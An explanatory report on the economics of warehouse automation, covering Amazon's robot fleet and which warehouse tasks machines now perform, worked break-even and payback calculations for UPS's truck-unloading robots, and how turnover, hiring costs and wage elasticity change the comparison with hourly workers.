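# Warehouse Robots and Hourly Workers: Cost Structure, Adoption and Employment

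## What do warehouse workers do, and which of their tasks do robots now perform?

Warehouse robots carry, store, sort or pick up goods. Companies buy them to save labour, deliver faster and spare workers heavy lifting. Even when a robot does the same job as an hourly worker, the company pays for the robot mostly in advance, and the cost stays much the same however much it is used, whereas the worker is paid for the hours worked. Much of the economics of warehouse automation follows from this difference, including why robots pay off in some warehouses and lose money in others.

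How much a robot can save depends first on which job it takes over, because some warehouse jobs absorb far more labour than others.

### One order, from the dock to the driver

The steps vary little between warehouses. In *Design and control of warehouse order picking* (2007), a research survey, de Koster, Le-Duc and Roodbergen explain that workers receive goods, put them away, pick them when an order comes in, sort them by customer, and ship them.

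Amazon's building in Wilmington, Delaware, is a fulfilment centre, a warehouse where workers pick customers' orders from stock and pack them. About 4,500 people work there at any given time, and about five million products pass in and out in an average week, according to *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*, a report by the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY. Goods that arrive by sea go first to another warehouse, where workers split the container loads into pallets, and trucks bring the pallets to Wilmington. Workers unload them at the receiving dock, unpack the goods and put them on shelves, and the website then shows the products as available. When a customer orders one, software works back from the delivery date to choose the building that will fill the order. A picker takes the item from its shelf and packs it in a box by hand, and a machine applies the shipping label. Conveyors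 and chutes carry the box towards the right truck, and workers load it. The parcel's last stop before delivery is a delivery station, where staff sort parcels by driver's route.

Picking takes the most labour. De Koster and colleagues estimate that it accounts for as much as 55% of a warehouse's total operating expense, which includes more than wages. The estimate predates the spread of shelf-carrying robots, so it fits a manual warehouse better than one of Amazon's.

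In a traditional warehouse, according to Keith and La's *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024), each picker receives an order, walks the aisles and puts the items one by one into a container. Travel is often the largest part of picking time, though several case studies found that other activities add substantially to it. Collecting several orders on one trip shortens the walk per item, but somebody then has to separate the orders. In 2007, de Koster and colleagues estimated from their own experience that people on foot or on low vehicles did the picking in over 80% of Western European systems. Most warehouse robots are meant to save this labour.

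### What each machine replaces

Conveyors and sorters replace carrying and hand sorting. A conveyor moves boxes between work stations, and a sorter scans each label and diverts the parcel to the lane or chute for its destination. Both are fixed in place, so they suit a steady stream of boxes along a route that does not change.

Automated storage saves workers the walk to the shelf. In the usual design, a crane runs along an aisle of racks, fetches a pallet or bin and brings it to a worker at the end of the aisle. The worker takes out the pieces needed and the crane puts the rest back. When bins come to a stationary worker who distributes small items among many orders, a well-managed system can reach about 500 items per worker per hour. De Koster and colleagues point out that picking is the most labour-intensive operation in a manual warehouse and a very capital-intensive one in an automated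 warehouse, so spending on machinery replaces part of the payroll. Amazon's current system of this type, Sequoia, keeps stock in containers that mobile robots carry to the racks or straight to a picker. The one in Shreveport, Louisiana, holds more than 30 million items, according to Amazon.

Mobile robots also replace walking, but without the racks and cranes. The best-known design is a low, flat machine that drives under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to a worker who stands still. Wilmington has about 6,000 robots, most of them evidently of this general type, and its pickers no longer walk miles each day. Other robots meet the picker at the shelf, where the picker moves the product a short distance onto the robot, which then hauls it.

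These machines differ in how they find their way. Automated guided vehicles, which date from the 1950s, depend on guides installed in the building. Newer autonomous mobile robots use cameras and laser scanners to map their surroundings and steer around obstacles. Amazon uses both approaches. Its shelf-carrier Hercules reads a grid of markers on the floor and stays in an area that only authorised specialists may enter. Proteus, which hauls carts of parcels to the loading dock, can travel among workers. Amazon described both robots in a late 2024 account of the eight robotic systems at Shreveport.

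Robotic arms take over handling, which has proved harder to automate than walking. Keith and La explain that a robot has only the gripper fitted to it, and its software must work out how to hold each object without dropping it. People easily handle products of almost any shape, but they tire from walking back and forth across the building. In 2007, machines did the picking only in special cases, such as when goods were small or valuable.

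Amazon first used its robotic arms on parcels, which are easier to grip than loose products. Robin lifts packages off a conveyor with suction cups and sets them on mobile robots. By 2025, more than 1,000 Robin arms were in use and had sorted over two billion packages, by Amazon's count. Cardinal takes packages of up to 50 pounds from a pile, scans the label and places them in carts. Sparrow moves individual products from one container to another, and its latest version can handle over 200 million different products. Vulcan, which Amazon introduced in 2025, picks and stows items with a sense of touch. A later update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (2025) states that Amazon stopped using Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms, within months of unveiling it.

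Machines also pack some orders. At Amazon's Shreveport fulfilment centre, a machine measures each order with sensors, makes a paper bag to fit and seals it with heat. By late 2024 Amazon had converted more than 120 such machines, at over 20 American fulfilment centres, from plastic to paper.

Truck-unloading robots reach into a trailer and move boxes onto a conveyor, replacing one of the more physically demanding jobs in the warehouse. There is little evidence of how widely Amazon uses them. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that the company's robots help unload trucks but gives no numbers.

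Humanoid robots, which have arms and legs, could in principle work in any building that suits people. Chain Store Age, a retail trade magazine, lists Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, among the machines in Amazon's warehouses. It also mentions reported experiments with delivering parcels using prototypes from the Chinese firm Unitree. Neither robot seems to do much of the work yet. Amazon's list of the systems that move an order through its Shreveport warehouse includes no humanoids.

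### Amazon's fleet since 2012

Amazon calls itself the world's largest manufacturer and operator of mobile robots, and it publishes more about them than most companies do, so it features heavily in accounts of the subject. In March 2012, it announced that it would buy Kiva Systems, the Massachusetts company that made the shelf-carrying robots, for about $775 million in cash (Amazon, 2012). Amazon said it aimed to bring products directly to the employees who pick, pack and stow them. It later renamed the business Amazon Robotics.

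Amazon's fleet then grew from 15,000 robots in 2014, according to Fortune (2019), to 350,000 in 2021 and 750,000 by June 2023, according to Business Insider, which drew on Amazon's blog posts. Amazon's 2022 figure of more than 520,000 counts only drive units, the machines that carry things. In June 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, at a fulfilment centre in Japan, and that its fleet was spread over more than 300 facilities. These are round numbers from company announcements that define the fleet slightly differently, so they are a better guide to the trend than to growth in any one year.

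Hercules, the robot that succeeded Kiva's design, lifts about 567 kilograms. It has half as many parts as the older model and is about 20 centimetres high instead of 30, which leaves more room for stock. These details come from *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

Few of Amazon's million robots do the work of human hands. Most of them move and transport things, Scott Dresser, who runs the company's robotics business, told *Ars Technica* in October 2026. Only several thousand are arms that can grasp a product or a parcel, 虎嗅网 reports. Amazon plans to more than double that number during 2026, according to GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle. Even then, arms would make up no more than a few percent of the fleet.

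The number of robots in a building is a poor measure of how automated it is. Wilmington has more robots than people on site, yet its workers still pick and pack by hand. Shreveport has about 1,000 robots and 2,000 employees, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots*, and there the robots do almost everything once an item is in its package. (Even that count is uncertain, because Amazon writes of "many thousands" of robotic systems at Shreveport, presumably including smaller equipment.) Amazon's statement that robots help with 75% of customer orders calls for similar caution, since an order would seem to qualify even if a robot only carried the shelf.

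### What people still do by hand

At a typical Amazon fulfilment centre, most of the remaining manual work happens before the parcel is sealed. People unload the pallets, unpack the goods, put them on the shelves and take them off again. Sorting is much more automated. At Wilmington, about two dozen robotic arms and the mobile robots they load sort an average of about 80% of packages. New robots there are meant to bring containers of packages to the dock door, but a worker still loads the containers onto the truck.

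Robots that move freely among workers are also used less widely than Amazon's publicity might suggest. Proteus works only in dock areas, at 25 American sites, according to *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Amazon expects to bring a version that can do more tasks to Europe in the first half of 2027.

Delivery stations are the clearest example of buildings with little automation. GeekWire found that they were still mostly manual as of August 2026, with workers often sorting parcels by hand, loading them into bags and setting the bags out for drivers.

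Amazon has been testing equipment for these stations in Dortmund, Germany. A tipper empties carts onto a conveyor, so workers don't have to lift the parcels out. A scanner captures each parcel from six sides. Projected light shows workers which parcel belongs with which route, and a system called ZancaSort brings parcels and their bags to a worker at a comfortable height. In Amazon's vision of the future station, machines remove most of the lifting, scanning and walking, but a worker still puts each parcel in its bag.

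Amazon may have more ambitious plans. *Business Insider* reported in 2026 that an internal project, Tetromino, aimed to build "fully automated" delivery stations, possibly with technology from the Californian start-up Boxbot. Boxbot's conveyors and storage trays put parcels in order for loading a vehicle, a process the company says is up to ten times faster than manual methods. Amazon told GeekWire that the reported details were inaccurate and did not reflect its current plans, so the report suggests interest in full automation but does not establish a schedule.

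### Fixed costs, variable costs and the terms that go with them

Four terms are enough to begin comparing warehouse robots with the people who do the same work. A café's choice between buying a dishwasher and paying someone by the hour to wash dishes illustrates all four.

The price of the dishwasher is a **fixed cost** because it does not change with the number of plates. The washer-up's pay is a **variable cost** because it rises and falls with the number of plates, assuming the owner can send the person home when the sink is empty. The **loaded wage** is the full hourly cost of a worker to the employer, made up of pay, benefits, payroll taxes and insurance. **Utilisation** is the number of hours the dishwasher does useful work in a year, or that number as a share of the hours it could work. A café that serves only lunch may run its machine for an hour a day, while a hotel kitchen runs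 the same model from breakfast to midnight. Both paid the same price, but the hotel spreads it over far more plates.

Automating a warehouse requires a large upfront investment in robots, racks and installation, which Keith and La put at $150 to $200 per square foot for a "smart" warehouse. The return on that investment depends partly on how heavily the equipment is used. WHYY reports that the sorting arms at Wilmington can process 150% more packages than people can, in part because they take no breaks and run 24 hours a day. Their advantage would therefore shrink in a building with only enough parcels for one shift.

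The cost of robots has to be compared with the loaded wage, the full hourly cost of employing a worker. WHYY reported that average pay in Amazon's American fulfilment and operations jobs was $22 an hour, or $29 with benefits by the company's estimate. Payroll taxes and insurance may well be extra. Amazon has since raised average pay to nearly $24 an hour. It declined to tell WHYY what its robots cost to buy and maintain, so outsiders have to estimate those costs.

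## How does a firm work out whether a robot is cheaper than an hourly worker?

Outsiders know more about robot costs at UPS, the American parcel carrier, than at Amazon, because the price of one UPS order leaked. UPS would spend $120 million on 400 truck-unloading robots, according to Bloomberg's *UPS Buys Hundreds of Robots to Unload Trucks in Automation Push* (2025), which cited people familiar with the matter. That is $300,000 each. Pickle Robot, a start-up in Charlestown, Massachusetts, makes the machine, which has an arm with a suction gripper and a mobile base.

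A longer version of the story, Transport Topics' *UPS Purchases 400 Robots to Unload Trucks in Automation Push*, adds that UPS planned to install the robots from the second half of 2026 into 2027. It also repeats Pickle's claim that a robot typically pays for itself in about 18 months through saved labour. Anyone can test that claim with simple arithmetic that works for any warehouse robot.

UPS told Bloomberg that contract details are private, so it is unclear whether the $300,000 includes software, servicing and conveyors. The calculations here treat that figure as the price of the robot alone.

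### Spreading the price over the years

A firm first turns the robot's price into a yearly cost. Dividing $300,000 by, say, seven years of use gives about $42,900 a year, but this leaves out interest. A firm that borrows the money pays interest on it, and a firm that pays cash gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere.

Suppose the firm pays off the price P in n equal yearly instalments of A, at an interest rate r. An instalment due in t years is worth only A / (1 + r)^t today, because that smaller sum, invested now, would grow into A by then. Together the instalments must be worth the price:

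P = A / (1 + r) + A / (1 + r)^2 + … + A / (1 + r)^n

Summing the series and solving for A gives the instalment. Adding the yearly upkeep M gives the **annualised cost**:

annualised cost = P × r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1) + M

If the UPS robot lasts seven years, interest is 10% and yearly upkeep is 15% of the price, or $45,000, the fraction is 0.2054. The instalment is then about $61,600, and adding upkeep brings the annualised cost to about $106,600.

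Dividing that sum by the robot's utilisation gives its cost per hour.

| Hours of use a year | Roughly | Robot's cost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | one weekday shift | $53 |
| 4,000 | two weekday shifts | $27 |
| 6,000 | three weekday shifts | $18 |

The robot costs $106,600 a year, which would pay for about 3,550 hours of work at a loaded wage of $30 an hour, or about 68 hours a week. The robot is cheaper only if the work takes more hours than that, and at 6,000 hours it saves about $73,000 a year.

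### What an hour of warehouse work costs

The $30 is also an assumption, but official figures can replace it. In October 2026 nonsupervisory staff in American warehouses earned an average of $25.83 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage* page. Median hourly pay in the industry in 2025 was $22.06 for people who move goods by hand, $21.49 for stock clerks and order fillers, and $23.16 for forklift drivers.

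None of these figures includes benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts the average loaded wage in private-sector transport and material-moving jobs at $35.81 in March 2026, of which $24.66 was pay. That group includes truck drivers, who earn more than dock workers. If benefits make up the same share of the total for hand movers, their loaded wage is about $32, a little above Amazon's own $29 estimate, and the break-even point drops to about 3,330 hours.

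A full-time worker in this group of jobs costs $39.56 an hour and a part-timer $26.50, mostly because part-timers get lower pay and fewer benefits. The robot breaks even at about 2,700 hours a year when compared with the full-timer and about 4,020 when compared with the part-timer. A robot that runs 3,500 hours a year could therefore save money if it replaces full-time workers but lose money if it replaces part-timers.

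UPS's hourly labour costs are probably at the high end. The Teamsters union represents its package handlers, and unionised workers in transport and warehousing cost $76.80 an hour, against $39.48 for nonunion workers. The union figure surely overstates the cost of someone unloading a truck, since it includes drivers and aircraft crew. But even if an hour of unloading costs UPS only $50, the robot breaks even at about 2,130 hours, slightly more than one full-time shift works in a year.

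### Checking the interest, the upkeep and the life

Firms usually set a minimum return for a project, called a hurdle rate or discount rate. Gormsen and Huber's *Corporate Discount Rates* (2025) cites surveys in which roughly 90% of large firms use such rates to decide on investments. Firms also seem to act on these rates. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* describes a database of 3,000 firms, in which a firm that raises its rate invests less the following year. *Hurdle Rates*, an article in the finance newsletter The Diff, gives 12% and 15% as common choices. At 15%, the UPS robot costs about $117,100 a year and breaks even at 3,900 hours instead of 3,550. This shifts the break-even point less than the difference between part-time and full-time labour does.

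Upkeep is harder to estimate. IEEE Spectrum's *No Human Can Match This High-Speed Box-Unloading Robot Named After a Pickle* reports a rare public figure from Pickle's chief executive, Andrew Meyer, given when the company launched an early version in 2021. He said the robot cost $50,000 to $100,000 to deploy and about the same amount each year to operate. With the same interest rate and life, that comes to between $60,000 and $120,500 a year. The split between purchase and running costs differs greatly from the assumed one, but the earlier estimate of $106,600 falls within this range. If UPS had to pay Meyer's running costs on top of $300,000 per robot, the annualised cost could reach $161,600, and each robot would need to work nearly 5,400 hours a year to break even.

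The seven-year life may be an overestimate for a machine that works around the clock. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025), a study of a robot that stocks supermarket shelves, assumes a $25,000 machine lasts only 5,000 hours. The energy costs in *Models Matter* (2026), a study of assembly robots, imply a life of about 20,000 hours. Pickle's arm is a heavy industrial model and should outlast both. If it lasted only 20,000 hours, three-shift use would wear it out in a little over three years, and it would cost about $26 an hour instead of $18.

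### From hours to boxes

A firm also has to compare how much work the robot and the person do in an hour. The amounts are rarely equal, and ignoring the difference can reverse the answer. *From Pixels to Shelf* concludes that its supermarket robot, at $5 an hour, costs considerably less per year than a person. But the person stocks shelves about ten times faster, so the robot needs ten hours, or $50, to do what the person does in one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the full cost of a material mover in retail at about $25 an hour, so the person costs about half as much per item.

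A firm therefore needs the cost per item. Let F be the robot's annualised cost, v_h the variable cost of moving one box by hand, and v_r the variable cost of moving it by robot. Handling Q boxes a year costs v_h × Q by hand and F + v_r × Q by robot. The two are equal at the break-even volume:

Q* = F / (v_h − v_r)

For the UPS robot, this example uses the "600+" picks an hour advertised in a Pickle Robot (2023) brochure and assumes for now that a worker keeps the same pace. At $30 an hour, unloading by hand costs 5 cents a box. The robot's variable cost can be treated as zero if electricity is the only one, because *Models Matter* estimates that energy costs about $800 over the life of a small arm whose hardware costs $40,000. The break-even volume Q* is then 106,600 / 0.05, or about 2.1 million boxes a year. At the two hours per truck that Pickle quotes, each robot would have to unload about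 seven trucks every weekday.

The best figure for what such robots handle in practice comes from Boston Dynamics, a competitor of Pickle. Its Stretch robots unload about 800,000 cases a week worldwide, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). If Stretch cost as much as Pickle's robot, that volume would be enough for about 20 machines to break even. Boston Dynamics did not give the size of its fleet, but it named eleven customers in North America and Europe, so it probably has more than 20 robots, and many of them may be well short of break-even by this measure. If people unload only 300 boxes an hour, the break-even volume halves, and 800,000 cases a week would support about 40 robots.

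### Speed, human help and mistakes

Because the robot's own variable cost is so small, its speed hardly affects the break-even volume, but it does determine how many hours the robot needs to reach that volume. Pickle's published speeds have varied, from an average of 1,600 boxes an hour at the 2021 launch to more than 600 in the 2023 brochure. MIT News' *Robots that spare warehouse workers the heavy lifting*, from December 2025, gives a range of 400 to 1,500, depending on the boxes' size and weight. At 1,500 an hour, the robot would unload 2.1 million boxes in about 1,420 hours, less than one full-time shift. At 400, it would need 5,330 hours, or more than two and a half shifts. The size and weight of the boxes a dock receives may therefore matter as much as how many it receives.

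The break-even volume depends on the worker's speed. IEEE Spectrum estimated that a person in top form can unload about 800 boxes an hour, though few people could keep that up for a whole shift inside a hot trailer. At a steady 400 an hour, unloading by hand costs 7.5 cents a box, and the robot breaks even at only 1.4 million boxes.

In some jobs robots already work at nearly human speed. *Stow* (2025) compares Amazon's shelf-stocking robots with people doing the same job on the same floor. In March 2025 the robots averaged 224 units an hour and the people 243, so each robot hour replaced about 55 minutes of a person's time. The study also estimates that people would work 4.5% faster if robots took only the top rows, since people would no longer need stepladders. A firm would miss that gain if it compared only one robot with one worker.

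Robots also need help from staff. In Robotics 24/7's *Truck Unloading a Solvable Problem for Automation, Says Pickle Robot CEO*, Meyer said there is no "fully lights-out solution to truck unloading". Staff position the machine, check the trailer for hazards and clear away packages the robot cannot handle. In 2021 Meyer estimated that one person could look after five robots, and that a robot might need help every five minutes on difficult loads. These estimates agree if each interruption takes a minute, since each robot would then need twelve minutes of help an hour, a fifth of one person's time.

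At $30 an hour, a fifth of a worker's time costs $6 an hour, or 1 cent for each of 600 boxes. That raises the break-even volume from 2.1 million boxes to $106,600 / ($0.05 − $0.01), or about 2.7 million, which is 4,440 hours of work. A dock with a single robot still needs someone to watch it. If that person could do nothing else, the robot's variable cost would be 5 cents a box, the same as unloading by hand, and the firm would not break even at any volume.

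A robot's mistakes can cost a firm more than the human help it needs. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) explains why the cost of a failed pick varies so much. If the item stays in its container undamaged, the robot tries again. If it falls on the floor, a person may have to fetch it, and it may block other robots. If the robot picks up two items at once, the error affects later steps. If the robot damages an item, the firm has to replace it.

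When labour costs only a few cents an item, even a small increase in damage can make a robot uneconomic. To take an invented example, suppose the truck unloader damages one more box in every thousand than people do, at $20 a box. This adds 2 cents to the cost of every box. Together with the cent for supervision, it cuts the saving to 2 cents a box and raises the break-even volume to 5.3 million boxes a year. At 600 boxes an hour, the robot would have to work about 8,900 hours a year, more than the 8,760 hours available.

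### Installation

A robot usually costs more than its purchase price. *Models Matter* multiplies the price of its robot by 1.33 to cover mounting hardware, safety paperwork and consumables. The same multiplier would add about $100,000 to the cost of each UPS robot. Spreading that over seven years would raise the annualised cost to about $127,000 and the break-even point to 4,230 hours.

The actual extra cost may be smaller for this robot. Pickle says its system needs no connection to the warehouse's software, and UPS can put it in existing buildings. But it needs a powered conveyor behind it and a person or machine at the other end to remove boxes as fast as they arrive. If the boxes are removed more slowly, the robot has to wait and its hourly cost rises.

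By contrast, much of the money spent on racks, cranes and conveyors built into a warehouse goes on fitting them to that one building. René de Koster, a logistics professor in Rotterdam who co-wrote the 2007 survey of order picking, told Issue Number One, a City University of New York journalism site, in 2026 that some automation is "so costly, it's very hard to earn them back".

### Does the robot pay for itself in 18 months?

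The **payback period** is the price divided by the yearly saving. To pay back $300,000 in 18 months, a robot must save $200,000 a year. At $30 an hour, that is about 6,700 hours of work a year, or more than three full-time jobs. Covering the assumed $45,000 of yearly upkeep as well raises the total to about 8,170 hours.

Whether a robot is cheaper than hourly workers depends on how many shifts it runs and how many workers it replaces. The table assumes a loaded wage of $30 an hour, a five-day week and $45,000 of upkeep, and it leaves out the cost of supervision and mistakes.

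| Workers replaced per shift | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 17 years | 45 months | 25 months |
| Two | 45 months | 18 months | 11 months |

Pickle's own estimate of the labour saved points to the top row. On an older product page, *Big Dill, the Unload Robot*, Pickle Robot wrote that automating the picking could save "up to 1 FTE per shift", or one full-time job. At $30 an hour, a robot that replaces one person takes more than 18 months to pay for itself even when it runs day and night. On a single shift it would wear out long before it paid for itself.

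To meet the 18-month claim at this wage, the robot has to replace two people on each of two shifts. It could do so where two people normally unload a trailer together, or where the freight suits it well enough that it works twice as fast as a person. If labour costs $50 an hour, the robot has to replace only one worker per shift, provided it runs about 4,900 hours a year, a little under two and a half shifts. The 18-month claim is therefore conceivable for UPS on its busiest docks.

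The claim also predates the UPS order, since it was already in the 2023 brochure. At the costs Meyer gave in 2021, an 18-month payback required the robot to replace only 2,800 to 5,600 hours a year, so that payback may have been easier to achieve with an earlier, cheaper machine. Pickle's customers were also not a random sample of warehouses. Meyer told Robotics 24/7 that the company could quickly assess which prospects would see a fast return, and those with quiet docks presumably did not buy.

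Slow adoption is another reason to doubt that an 18-month payback is typical of warehouses. A robot that pays for itself that fast and lasts seven years earns about 65% a year, several times the 12% or 15% that firms commonly require. If most docks could expect such a return, firms should be buying these robots as fast as Pickle can make them. Yet in December 2025 Bloomberg reported that people still did most of the unloading, and UPS placed its order only after years of trials. Some of the delay may come from caution about a new technology, but some probably comes from docks where a robot wouldn't save enough to justify its cost.

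### Why payback and net present value can disagree

Payback is popular because it is simple, but it ignores everything that happens after the robot has paid for itself. **Net present value** counts the whole life of the investment. It converts each year's saving S into today's money at the firm's hurdle rate, adds the results and subtracts the price:

net present value = S / (1 + r) + S / (1 + r)^2 + … + S / (1 + r)^n − P

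A positive result means that the robot earns more than the hurdle rate.

The two measures can rank the same purchase differently. For example, a logistics company could put a $300,000 robot on either of two docks. On the busy dock, it would replace two people on each of two shifts and save $204,600 a year after upkeep, but the customer's contract ends in three years and the robot would then be worth nothing. On the steady dock, it would replace one person on each of three shifts and save $142,200 a year for seven years.

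| | Busy dock, three years | Steady dock, seven years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payback period | 18 months | 25 months |
| Net present value at 10% | $209,000 | $392,000 |

A manager using payback would choose the busy dock, while one using net present value would choose the steady dock, which is worth nearly twice as much by that measure. The steady dock is worth more only because it lasts longer. If the company could replace each three-year contract at the busy dock with an equally good one, buying a new robot each time, the busy dock would come out slightly ahead, at about $84,000 a year against $80,600. The choice therefore depends on how sure the company is of finding the next contract, which neither method estimates.

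Rising wages also have little effect on the payback period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* shows that the cost of employing transport and material-moving workers rose about 3.4% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. If wages kept rising at that rate while upkeep stayed flat, the robot on the steady dock would be worth about $478,000 instead of $392,000. Its payback period would shorten by less than a month, because most of the extra saving comes after the robot has paid for itself.

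## Is a robot's cost really fixed, and a worker's cost really variable?

The UPS robot's break-even point of about 3,550 hours a year assumes that a worker costs $30 for every hour worked and nothing otherwise. But a firm also spends money on each worker before the first useful hour, and it can rent a robot instead of buying one. A worker's cost is therefore partly fixed and a robot's cost can be partly variable, though the two effects differ in size.

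### Hiring as an investment

In "Labor as a Quasi-Fixed Factor" (1962), the economist Walter Oi argued that the cost of labour is partly fixed. Wages, which vary with the work done, are the largest part of that cost, he wrote in a passage quoted in Uneasy Money's *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016). But the firm also pays to recruit and train each worker, which Oi regarded as an investment in the workforce. This spending is a **quasi-fixed cost**, which a firm pays once per worker, however many hours they work. Training raises the worker's output, but recruiting and paperwork do not.

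Oi (1983), in *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, restated the argument as a formula. A firm hires until the value of what one more worker produces equals W + q, where W is the wage and q is the cost of recruiting and training, spread over the worker's expected stay. A robot's price can be spread over its life in the same way. The main difference is that a worker may stay only a few months.

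A firm can't recover what it spent on hiring and training a worker, so, as Oi points out, it will keep the worker as long as the work is worth more than W alone. A robot therefore has to cost less than W to replace trained staff, but only less than W + q if it saves the firm from hiring new staff. This makes robots a little easier to justify in a growing warehouse, or in one where people leave quickly.

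### What turnover adds to the hourly cost

Suppose a warehouse spends $3,000 on each recruit, including advertising, background checks, the trainer's time and the recruit's lower output in the first weeks. Its loaded wage is $30 an hour, a full-time year is 2,000 hours, and the periods are short enough to ignore interest. The last column shows the hours at which the UPS robot, with its annualised cost of $106,600, breaks even.

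| Average stay | Workers leaving per year, as a share of jobs | Recruiting and training, per hour | Total cost per hour | Robot's break-even hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 25% | $0.38 | $30.38 | 3,510 |
| 25 months | 48% | $0.72 | $30.72 | 3,470 |
| 8 months | 150% | $2.25 | $32.25 | 3,310 |

Even very high turnover lowers the robot's break-even point by only about 7%. The effect is larger for part-timers. Someone who works 20 hours a week and leaves after eight months costs the firm an extra $4.50 an hour, because the same $3,000 is spread over half as many hours. This offsets part of the saving from part-timers' lower pay and smaller benefits.

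Delmez and Vandenberghe found the same pattern in Belgian company data. In industries with larger quasi-fixed costs, employees worked more hours a year and fewer had part-time contracts. They estimate these costs at around 20% of total labour costs, compared with 1% to 7% in the table. Their estimate covers many industries and every cost that doesn't depend on hours, so it should be higher than the cost of recruiting and training alone. Warehouse jobs may also be cheap to fill. Oi notes that orientation costs little when a job consists of simple tasks that are similar across firms.

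### How long warehouse workers stay

Official American turnover figures combine warehouses with transport and utilities. In that sector, an average of 4.0% of workers left their jobs each month in 2025, or about 48% over the year, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). The rate for warehouses is probably higher, because the sector includes pilots and power-station staff, who presumably stay longer than pickers.

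Fewer transport and warehousing workers are quitting than a few years ago. Monthly quits averaged 3.0% of the workforce in 2022 and 2.2% in 2025, and the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 4. Quits levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* (2026) again gives 2.2% for September 2026. Employers lay off or dismiss another 1.6% a month, compared with 1.2% across the private sector, so they seem more willing than most to treat labour as a variable cost.

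Amazon's turnover has been far higher. Fortune (2022) reported on a leaked company memo that put attrition at 123% in 2019 and 159% in 2020, when the rates for the wider sector were 46% and 59%. *The New York Times* found that Amazon was losing about 3% of its hourly staff each week even before the pandemic. That is roughly 150% a year, which means replacing the equivalent of the whole hourly workforce every eight months, according to The Independent's *Staff turnover at Amazon warehouses is staggeringly high, according to NYT investigation*.

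Estimates from public data also show high turnover. The National Employment Law Project, an American workers' rights group, found that turnover averaged 124% in 2020 in five New Jersey counties where Amazon employed about half or more of all warehouse workers. That was almost double the rate at the state's other warehouses. The group's earlier study of Californian counties with Amazon fulfilment centres, summarised by the Economic Policy Institute, found that warehouse turnover rose from 38.1% in 2011 to 100.9% in 2017. Amazon didn't cause the whole increase, since jobs were scarce in 2011 and workers had more reason to stay.

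The latest of these figures are from about 2021. Amazon's turnover has probably fallen since, if only because quits have fallen across the sector, but there seems to be no newer public figure.

### What Amazon's turnover costs

In a leaked document from early 2022, Amazon's researchers estimated that attrition in the division that runs its warehouses cost $8 billion a year, according to Engadget's *Amazon’s attrition costs $8 billion annually according to leaked documents*. Amazon would not confirm or deny the figures, and told Engadget that internal documents are sometimes rejected or corrected.

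The documents give somewhat different totals for the cost of attrition. One total is $8 billion, but another document estimated that cutting attrition by 15% would save $726 million, which implies a total of about $4.8 billion. The smaller figure may leave out dismissals. Resignations were about twice as common as dismissals and layoffs combined, so they would account for about $5.3 billion of the $8 billion.

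Either total can be used for a rough check of the $3,000 in the example. Amazon employed about 1.6 million people at the end of 2021, most of them in warehouses and delivery. If turnover was 100% to 150%, 1.6 million to 2.4 million people left in a year, and each departure cost $3,300 to $5,000 using the higher total, or $2,000 to $3,000 using the lower one. At $5,000, a worker who stays eight months costs an extra $3.75 an hour instead of $2.25, and the robot breaks even at about 3,160 hours.

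Averages also don't show how quickly many recruits leave. According to the leaked documents, only one in three people hired in 2021 stayed for 90 days or more. A full-time recruit who leaves within 90 days works at most about 510 hours, so $3,000 of recruiting and training adds at least $5.80 to the cost of each hour. Much of Amazon's turnover cost probably comes from these short stays.

### Why the next worker can cost more than the wage

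A small warehouse can usually hire one more person at the going rate. A very large employer may have already hired most of the local people willing to work at its current pay, in which case it must offer more to attract others. It can't easily offer the higher rate only to newcomers, because experienced staff would then earn less than recruits doing the same job. So it raises pay for everyone, and the raise for existing staff is part of the cost of hiring new people.

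The size of this effect depends on the labour-supply elasticity, the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when it raises pay by 1%. If E is the elasticity, w the wage and N the number of workers, the wage bill is w × N, and one more worker adds

w × (1 + 1/E)

Emanuel and Harrington (2026), in *The Payoffs of Higher Pay*, estimated E from the personnel records of a Fortune 500 company with more than forty warehouses. The company introduced a minimum wage of $15 an hour for all its staff, including sales and service workers. Half of the warehouses already paid more than that, and the rest had to raise pay by 50 cents to $2. Head office set the policy, so local managers did not choose which warehouses got raises. Emanuel and Harrington compared how warehouses changed after raises of different sizes. A raise of $1 an hour, or 5.5%, halved the rate at which workers left, which implies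 an elasticity of around nine.

With a labor supply elasticity of nine, a site that pays 1,000 people $24 an hour must raise pay by 1%, to $24.24, to hire 90 more. Each new worker then costs $24.24 an hour plus $2.67 for a share of the other 1,000 workers' raises. The total is $26.91, 11% more than the new worker's wage.

That 11% could be too low for Amazon. The company in the study employed only 2% of the warehouse workers in its areas, so it could draw people from many competitors. In a county where Amazon already employs half of the warehouse workers, it has far fewer people left to attract. If the elasticity were four, the next worker would cost 25% more than the wage.

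But higher pay also benefits the firm. Emanuel and Harrington found that the $1 raise cut absences by 18.6% and increased the boxes moved per hour by 5.7%, slightly more than the 5.5% increase in pay, so the raise paid for itself. The company introduced its minimum wage during the pandemic, which weakens the evidence, but an earlier $2 raise at one warehouse had similar effects. The company had paid close to the middle of the range, so one that already pays more than its competitors might gain less.

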